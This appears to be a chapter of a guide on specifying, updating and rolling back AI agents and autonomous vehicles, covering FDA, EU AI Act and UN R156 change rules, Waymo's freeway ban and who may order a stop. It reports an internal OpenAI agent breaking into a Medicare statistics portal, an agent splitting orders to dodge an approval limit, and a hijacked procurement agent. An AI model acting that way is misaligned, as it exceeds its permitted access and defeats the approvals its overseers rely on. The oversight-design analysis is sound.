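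The purchasing agent makes about 1,700 purchases in the sixty days available to accept a replacement, fewer than the 2,300 needed per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The operator should therefore start replaying past purchases as soon as the provider announces the retirement, and release the new version while reverting to the old model is still possible. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* recommends running the full set of evaluations before any change of model, with separate reference results for each model.

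The operator can also prepare a second known-good version that uses another provider's model, although keeping two sets of instructions up to date takes more work. If a model has downloadable weights, the operator can keep a copy and continue using it after the provider retires the model, but such a model may be less capable and the operator has to run it. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

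If none of these is ready, the specification should name a fallback to use instead of a version rollback. For example, the purchasing agent could go back to drafting orders for a person to send. The entry for each known-good version should also include its model's retirement date, so that the operator finds out that a rollback target is gone before needing it.

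## Keeping the specification current and getting changes approved

A specification can go out of date even if nobody changes the system it describes. Suppose the finance team wrote the purchasing agent's rules when an order of 20 chairs cost $4,200 and needed no approval. If the price of a chair rises from $210 to $252, the same order costs $5,040 and has to wait for a manager's approval. The shuttle's surroundings can change too, for instance if the council replaces a junction on its route with a roundabout that the ODD doesn't cover.

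Systems also gain abilities that no rule covers. If the agent's email tool starts accepting attachments, the agent could send a supplier a rival's bid as a file, and a monitor that reads only the text of emails would miss it.

Users also find new purposes for a system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records that its makers never used to train or test it.

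Finally, exceptions accumulate. Each may be reasonable when somebody adds it, but twelve exceptions to one rule form 66 pairs, and any pair might conflict. Every exception should have an end date, so that somebody has to justify renewing it.

### Owners, hazards and tests

Each rule needs an owner, one person who decides what the rule should require and answers questions about it. The specification should also record which hazard the rule guards against and which test shows that the rule works.

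| Rule | Owner | Hazard | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments above $5,000 need approval | Finance manager | A large payment that nobody wanted | Propose a $6,000 payment without approval, which the payment service should refuse |
| The agent pays only to known bank details | Head of accounts | A thief redirects a payment | Send an invoice with new details, which the agent should hold |
| The shuttle leaves service at a gauge reading of 8 mm/h | Safety engineer | Longer stopping distances on a wet road | Feed the software a reading of 8.1 |

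These links show which hazards still need a rule and which rules may not work because they have no test. If nobody can name the hazard behind a rule, the owner can find out why somebody added it and then consider deleting it.

Certain events should make the owner review a rule immediately.

| Event | What the owner checks | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | Whether the system broke the rule or the rule allowed the harm | The rule's own tests and a replay of the incident |
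| Near miss | Whether a safeguard prevented the harm or only luck did | The rule's own tests and a replay of the near miss |
| New model | Every rule that depends on the model's judgement | All of them |
| New tool | What the tool can do that no rule covers, and whether its effects are reversible | Tests of permissions, rollbacks and rules about the same data |
| Wider ODD | Every figure that assumed the old limits | Simulator searches up to the new limits |

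Rules also need a fixed review date, because a gradual rise in the price of chairs triggers none of these reviews.

One change can affect several figures. Suppose the shuttle's makers raise its rain limit from 10 to 15 mm/h. With the same gauge error, the shuttle would leave service at a reading of 13 mm/h instead of 8. If heavier rain reduces the available braking from 3 to 2.5 m/s², the backup controller would have to take over 25 m before the end of the route instead of 21.7 m, and the following distance would have to increase too. The makers would edit only one line of the ODD, but they would need to repeat the tests for all three rules.

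### A revision after a near miss

Suppose the agent can order up to $5,000 of goods from one supplier in a calendar week without approval. A department asks for 30 chairs, which cost $6,300. On Friday the supplier has only 15 in stock, so the agent orders those for $3,150. On Monday it opens a second request and orders the other 15. Each week's total is below $5,000. A clerk notices the second order by chance and asks the finance manager, who is happy to approve it.

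The company lost nothing, but the agent made a $6,300 purchase without the approval the manager meant to require. The agent followed every rule, so the approval rule has to change, since a better model or a firmer prompt wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

The manager first proposes counting all orders from a supplier over any 14 days. When the team replays the last 2,300 purchases, this draft turns out to be too strict. After a manager has approved a $6,000 order, even a $30 box of pens from the same supplier needs another approval. The team therefore leaves approved orders out of the total:

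> □ (order(r, s, m) and m + T(s) > $5,000 → ◇⁻ approve(r, m))

Here r is the request number, s is the supplier, m is the sum, and T(s) is the total of the agent's unapproved orders from that supplier in the previous 13 days. In words, an order that would take the 14-day total above $5,000 needs prior approval for that request and sum.

The replay also helps the team choose the period. Suppose that over the twelve weeks, a 7-day period would have required 9 extra approvals, a 14-day period 20, and a 30-day period 75. The manager chooses 14 days because suppliers often take more than a week to restock and about two extra approvals a week are manageable.

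| Part | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Orders from one supplier above $5,000 in a calendar week need approval | Unapproved orders from one supplier may not exceed $5,000 in any 14 days |
| Owner | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Hazard | A large purchase goes through as several small ones | The same |
| Tests | The ordering system refuses the second of two $3,000 orders on the same day | The old test, and it refuses a second $3,150 order on day 14, accepts it on day 15, and accepts a $30 order the day after an approved $6,000 order |
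| Early warning | At 80% of the weekly limit | At 80% of the 14-day limit |

The team could easily have forgotten the last row, since the warning is a separate rule that uses the same total.

Six of the 20 extra approvals would be for one supplier, which delivers $2,600 of paper every week. The manager gives this supplier a $5,500 limit, which expires after six months, instead of exempting it. For the first two weeks, the ordering system only logs which orders the new rule would refuse, so the team can see them before the rule takes effect.

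### The FDA's change control plans

The finance manager can approve a new rule the same day, but a company that needs a regulator's approval may wait months, even for a change that makes its product safer. One remedy is for the regulator to approve a set of changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. A manufacturer usually needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, it can skip this step if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already authorised. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. The FDA's December 2024 edition describes the plan's three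 parts in detail:

- The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also states whether software or a person makes each change, how often, and whether every device gets the same one.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It fixes the pass marks beforehand.
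- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

The FDA also suggests a table that links each change to the methods for developing and testing it, much like the links between rules and tests described above.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

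The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the latest one, because small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, so a new version must show that it detects at least 93%. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose two points and bring detection down to 85%.

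In the first scenario, the retrained model meets these conditions, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In the second, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A listed change still has to follow the protocol. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for the correct answers than the one in the protocol, so the manufacturer also needs a new submission.

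### Failed updates in the FDA's guidance

The manufacturer should commit in the protocol to recording the failure and not making the change if a modified version fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved. The manufacturer may retest only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, as a faulty test computer presumably would be.

As with repeated checks during a release, each extra test is another chance of a wrong result. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

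The guidance is much less specific about an update that passes its tests and then performs badly in hospitals. An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how they will respond to unexpected problems and whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version "if applicable". The FDA doesn't state what those criteria should be. The intensive-care manufacturer could set its own, such as going back to the previous version if hospitals confirm that the update missed two emergencies the previous version would have detected.

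Companies also sometimes propose plans they don't need. The FDA's Jessica Paulsen said companies periodically submit them for changes that wouldn't require a new submission anyway, according to RAPS (2025), an association for regulatory professionals.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and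 takes on the provider's duties.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. A recruitment system could therefore learn from new applications, as long as it stays within the limits in its assessment.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. According to CERRE, the political agreement behind it moved the high-risk requirements to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. Buying office chairs is not a high-risk use, so the requirements would affect the purchasing agent only if the company used it for something like choosing staff.

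The AI Act differs from the FDA's system mainly in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews every change control plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that screens job applicants carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can decide which future changes count as foreseen. An authority might not examine that decision until something goes wrong.

The boundary is also unclear. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the definition vague and says this creates uncertainty for organisations. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. CERRE describes several changes to the retailer's recruitment system that are hard to classify, including retraining it on the last twelve months of applications and lowering the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. Lowering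 that score alters who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

Another of CERRE's examples shows how an approved change to one system can cause problems in another. A hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from a different vendor, uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

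### UN Regulation No. 156

An authority can approve a vehicle manufacturer's whole process for handling updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) takes this approach for vehicles that can receive software updates, in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The UN's text limits the certificate to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate.

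The shuttle's makers would have to identify every software version uniquely, including data that reveals whether anyone has altered it. Before each update they would record:

- its purpose and the systems it may affect
- whether those systems still meet the requirements for their approval
- whether the makers sought a new approval
- the conditions for installing it safely
- confirmation that it passed its tests

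The makers would also have to consider whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle after the update. If a new braking program makes those results out of date, the makers can't rely on the old approval. The regulation also requires a process for identifying how the updated system interacts with other systems, the check the hospital lacked.

The testing company UL and Sibros, which sells software for updating vehicles, give failed installations more attention than the FDA's guidance does. UL says manufacturers must be able to restore the previous state after a failed or interrupted update. Sibros (2021) says they should use a safe state where a rollback is impossible or undesirable, which for the shuttle could mean staying parked at the depot. Both cover updates that fail to install, so the operator needs its own rollback condition for an update that installs correctly but makes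 the shuttle drive badly.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2025/142* (2025) notes that a new series of amendments may require manufacturers to change their update systems.

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act | UN Regulation No. 156 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted in advance | Specific changes, with their tests and pass marks | Changes that the conformity assessment foresaw | The manufacturer's process for managing updates |
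| New approval or assessment needed | The plan omits a significant change, or the manufacturer departs from the plan | An unforeseen change affects compliance or the intended purpose | The update affects the vehicle's approval |
| Failed update | The manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) contain no rule | The vehicle returns to its previous version or enters a safe state |

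### Replacing a general-purpose model

Plans work best for changes whose effects the manufacturer can list. Retraining an alarm on more data, for example, should change its false alarm and detection rates, both of which the manufacturer can measure. A provider can foresee replacing the language model behind an agent, but it can't foresee all the effects, because the new model can behave differently in any part of the agent's work.

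CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in the recruitment system with a newer one, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. The AI Act leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change or the rule for continued learning covers it. It seems doubtful that the rule applies, since a system that receives a different model has not simply continued to learn. Relying on the initial assessment would be too easy if a provider could write "we may replace the model" and treat every later replacement as foreseen.

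CERRE wants the Commission's guidelines to include criteria for identifying significant changes in behaviour, examples of changes that do and do not qualify, and numerical thresholds where feasible. These would make decisions more predictable, but a threshold covers only what someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no threshold for sycophancy when it released the faulty GPT-4o update.

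The FDA is stricter. A plan should contain specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "any newer model" would probably be too broad. In the intensive-care example, if retraining produces an ability outside the plan, the manufacturer has to return to the FDA before offering it to hospitals. This is safer, but it depends on the manufacturer noticing the new ability.

Model developers mostly offer customers notice before retiring a model, and CERRE reports that some also let selected organisations try new versions in private before release. Developers also test new models on public comparison sites and with some of their existing users. Those tests can show which answers people prefer, but not whether a new model will follow one company's purchasing policy, so the operator has to check that itself.

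The finance team can also use its replay of 2,300 past purchases to find changes that nobody listed, by having a clerk read every case in which the old and new models act differently. If there are 92 such cases and each takes five minutes, the clerk needs about eight hours. The clerk might find that the new model adds a three-year warranty to every printer. A test of the existing rules would have missed this because no rule forbids it.

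The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make, and past purchases may not include the situations where the new model behaves unusually. A change that affects one purchase in 2,300 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the replay.

The team can therefore approve a procedure in advance instead of approving a model it hasn't seen:

| Result of the tests and the comparison | What the team does |
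| --- | --- |
| The new model passes every test, and the clerk finds no unacceptable difference | Releases it in stages without further approval |
| It fails a test | Records the failure and keeps the old model |
| It does something that no rule covers | Asks the finance manager to decide, and adds a rule before release |
| It needs a new tool or wider permissions | Treats this as a separate change, with its own review |

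This is easier to justify if software outside the model enforces the most important rules, as the payment service does with the $5,000 limit. A new model can still change how the agent reads a misleading email or chooses between suppliers, so the team should focus its testing on those decisions.

The procedure also has to fit the provider's timetable for retiring models. Sixty days' notice may be enough for the finance team, but a medical device manufacturer that needs a new FDA submission might still be waiting for a decision when the provider retires its model. The manufacturer should secure longer access by contract before building a device on a provider's model, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

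## Deciding who may order a rollback

The rollback condition for a changed supplier record leaves every decision to the company's own software and staff. This works when the company can find and repair the fault itself. But a supplier may be the first to notice a missing payment, the developer may be the only one who knows a version is faulty, and a regulator may want a vehicle off the road when its operator doesn't.

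### What each party knows and stands to lose

| Party | What it can detect | What it loses by reverting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic trigger | Breaches of written rules, almost at once | Nothing, so its designers have to allow for the cost of false alarms |
| Operator | Its own traces, accounts and complaints | Work or revenue while the system is out of service |
| Developer | Faults that appear across many customers | The new version's improvements, and some reputation |
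| Affected third party | The harm to itself, but rarely the cause | Anything it gained from the action or did in reliance on it |
| Regulator | Incident reports, complaints and any records the law lets it demand | No revenue, but the public may blame it for the disruption |

These losses can distort decisions. A company that earns money from every journey has a reason to treat a near miss as an isolated event. A supplier that the agent has paid twice has a reason to keep quiet, so the finance team can't rely on suppliers to report every mistake. A regulator that gets more blame for accidents than for delays may keep a ban in place longer than the evidence justifies.

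Several parties should each be able to stop the system, because no single party can detect every fault. Suppose a clerk, the developer and a supplier would each notice 60% of serious faults, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the purchasing agent alone, they will stop it after about 94% of serious faults (1 − 0.4³), compared with about 22% (0.6³) if all three have to agree.

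Requiring agreement is an advantage when deciding whether to resume work. If two reviewers would each wrongly accept a faulty repair 10% of the time, requiring both to approve it cuts the error rate to 1%. This again assumes that their errors are independent, which they aren't if both reviewers rely on the same test report from the developer.

Giving more people a stop button also produces more needless stops, and an outsider could abuse it. The company can limit both problems by letting each person stop only what they can judge. For instance, a supplier could freeze payments to its own account but not shut down the agent.

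### What official guidance and EU law require

CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on software agents on 1 May. Six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is advice and binds nobody. It recommends that organisations:

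- build in ways to audit and reverse an agent's work after each task
- keep versions and rollback mechanisms, so they can return to "known-good agent behaviours" when the agent becomes unpredictable
- restrict an agent's permissions automatically when unexpected behaviour appears
- reduce its autonomy and access in response to failures

The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They don't say who should order a rollback, but they address their advice on rollback mechanisms mainly to developers and vendors, and their advice on reducing autonomy mainly to vendors and operators. This division is sensible because an operator can't return to an earlier version unless the developer has made that possible.

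"Unexpected behaviour" is too vague for software to check, so an organisation would have to replace it with specific triggers, such as an unrequested edit to a supplier's record.

In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent, much like the purchasing agent, broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Because these actions are logged under the agent's identity, they look legitimate and nobody notices for some time. A supplier whose payment was diverted could notice before the finance team does, so suppliers need a telephone number that reaches someone with the power to stop payments.

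The Australian Government's standard for its own agencies is worded more strictly. Agencies "must" design fail-safes "such as automatic rollbacks", make them auditable, set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and link those switches to operational controls. The words "such as" may allow an agency to choose a different fail-safe. The standard doesn't specify who may use a kill switch, and it places no duty on private companies.

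The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will be legally binding once they take effect. They divide the powers among four parties:

- **The person overseeing the system.** Under Article 14, this person must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give the role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
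- **The organisation using the system.** If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.
- **The provider.** Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.
- **The authority.** Under Article 79, it can order corrective action, withdrawal or a recall.

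Someone the system has harmed can complain to the authority under Article 85 but can't order a stop. The Act doesn't specifically require a version rollback, but reinstating an earlier version could count as corrective action if that version complies.

These provisions wouldn't cover the purchasing agent's ordinary work, and the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate approval rules. Still, the point of Article 26 applies to both example systems, because a stop button is of little use if the clerk next to it needs a manager's permission to press it.

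### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026 a regulator and a company both took driverless cars off freeways. Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones that spring, some of them past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June and resumed the rides later in the year.

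The repair didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In early November three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and the next day another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents.

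California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order binds Waymo because it changes the company's operating permit.

The DMV has authority only in California, but all of Waymo's cars were at risk of making the same mistake. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars used freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo announced a pause in all five about a week after the California order. A specification could address this by requiring the operator to review the same activity everywhere within a day of any regulator's safety order.

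Removing freeways from the service narrowed the ODD, while rides on city streets continued. Neither Waymo nor the DMV responded with a version rollback. Returning to earlier software would have been a poor remedy, because the cars had also entered construction zones in the spring and Waymo may have had no known-good version for freeways.

Waymo then filed two federal recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The other recall concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed. A company that both develops and operates its cars can make such repairs quickly, without waiting for a regulator.

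But a quick repair may not work. Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations occurred after the company said it had deployed the fix. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to decide when service resumes.

### What Waymo must show before it returns

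The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has to prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable.

The incident count gives a rough idea of how much evidence this might take. Eleven incidents in 40 days is 0.275 a day. If the fault were still present and the cars drove as much as before, the chance of t days without an incident would be about e^(−0.275t), which falls below 5% after 11 days. Eleven incident-free days would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of what it was would take about 110.

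These are minimum figures, because three of the incidents happened on one day and probably weren't independent. The number of closures also varies with the season. Waymo can't collect the evidence from driverless rides while the ban lasts. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but if they covered a tenth of the old mileage, collecting the evidence would take three years instead of 110 days. Waymo will probably have to rely heavily on simulations and test tracks, so the DMV has to judge whether the closures staged there resemble real ones.

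California also gives emergency officials a narrower power that they can use much faster. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes electronic requests that manufacturers direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Vehicles already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News. Officials can therefore clear autonomous vehicles from the streets around a fire without understanding the software.

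Such an order could conflict with the shuttle's own rules. If the shuttle has just hit someone inside the area, the rule that keeps it still after a collision should take priority, and the operator should tell the officials immediately why it hasn't moved.

### The Medicare breach

Waymo's mistakes happened on public roads, where police and other drivers could see them, but an agent's mistakes can stay hidden from the people they affect. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

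| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
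| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but had no authority over the portal. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline or repaired it, but didn't know it needed to. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime.

The consequences were limited. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the agent reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. Services Australia could delete that file, but only OpenAI could delete its copies of the data, and no one could undo the fact that the agent had read the data. In *How we will do better for Australia*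 (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better.

People can't use a power to order a rollback if they don't know that anything has happened, so a specification should include a duty to tell them, with a named contact, a deadline and a requirement to keep trying until somebody answers. For the purchasing agent, the rule might require a manager to telephone the affected organisation within 24 hours of discovering unauthorised access.

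A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover the first 54 days, and could give a company a reason to delay looking. The operator also needs a monitor that flags any connection to a system outside the agent's permitted list, and someone to read those alerts every day.

### Getting other parties to accept a rollback

Even a well-informed operator can't reverse a payment unless the bank or the supplier cooperates. Chan and colleagues treat rollbacks as part of "agent infrastructure", the systems and protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They liken training an agent to behave well to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and emergency lanes.

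Chan and colleagues expect rollbacks to be useful even if few organisations adopt them, whereas a communication protocol needs both sides to use it. This is true for a company's own records, which it can restore alone, but less true for purchases, because the supplier has to accept the cancellation.

Suppliers have good reasons to resist letting customers void any order an agent placed. They may have to take back goods they have already packed or delivered. A dishonest customer could also find a lower price elsewhere and blame the agent for the original order. Suppliers might respond by charging agents more, delaying delivery until the cancellation period ends, or refusing to deal with agents.

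A rollback agreement is easier to accept if it covers only definite breaches, such as an order above $5,000 with no approval on record, and expires quickly. The evidence should come from a record the customer can't edit, such as the payment service's log. The supplier also needs to know whom to pursue if the claim is false. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that linking agents to legal identities could make others more willing to deal with them, because recourse would be easier.

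Easy rollbacks can also make customers careless. Suppose the purchasing agent orders the wrong goods in 2% of purchases, each return costs $420, and the company could catch every mistake by spending $5 of a clerk's time on each purchase. Checking is worthwhile overall, because it prevents an average of $8.40 in return costs per purchase (2% × $420). But if the supplier bears the whole cost of returns, the company saves $5 per purchase by not checking.

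A co-payment restores the incentive. If the company pays an amount c for each return, checking saves it money when:

> 0.02 × c > $5, so c > $250

Insurance could cover the remaining $170 or less, so that the supplier doesn't lose money on the customer's mistakes. Chan and colleagues mention insurance as one way to build trust between parties that use agents. An insurer could charge more to companies with frequent claims, or require them to run a monitor. But a policy that covered the whole $420 would remove the incentive again, so the company should still pay part of each claim.

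Credit-card disputes in the United States show that sellers can tolerate reversible payments. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and gives consumers 60 days after a statement to dispute a billing error in writing. The card issuer investigates the dispute, so the buyer can't void the payment alone.

The precedent only partly fits purchases made by an agent. In the example above, a $50 co-payment would be too small to justify checking, which would save the company only $1 per purchase but cost $5. A low limit makes more sense for a stolen card, because the cardholder can do little about a thief, whereas an agent's owner can restrict what the agent buys. A mistaken purchase may also count as authorised if the owner gave the agent the card. The rules on billing errors cover consumer credit, so a company would need to agree on similar terms with its bank and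 suppliers.

### Dividing the authority

For the two example systems, the division might be as follows.

| Decision | Shuttle | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | The shuttle's monitor, a passenger, the remote operator or the emergency services | The payment service or anyone on the finance team, while a supplier can freeze payments to itself |
| Undo an action | The operator | The software for records, and a clerk for payments |
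| Reinstate the previous version | The operator's duty engineer, once the shuttle has parked | The release software when the breach score reaches 20, or the finance manager |
| Resume work | The safety engineer and a second engineer who did not make the repair, plus the regulator if it ordered the stop | The finance manager and someone who did not make the repair |
| Inform outsiders | The operator's duty manager | The head of accounts |

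The table leaves out the developer because it should normally advise the operator and let the operator decide. A developer that can replace every customer's version at once could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake, in which one faulty file reached millions of computers. But the developer should be able to suspend a version it knows to be dangerous, provided each customer's fallback works without that version.

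Each person named also needs a deputy and a login that still works when the agent's access is gone. The operator can test this by asking the deputy to stop the system at an inconvenient time, such as a Sunday evening.

The developer may still want to reinstate the old version when the operator thinks that version is unsafe. In that case, neither should install anything until a named manager decides. Meanwhile, the shuttle can stay parked, and the purchasing agent can draft orders for a person to send. The manager needs a deadline, because every day of waiting costs the operator money and increases the pressure to restart without a decision.
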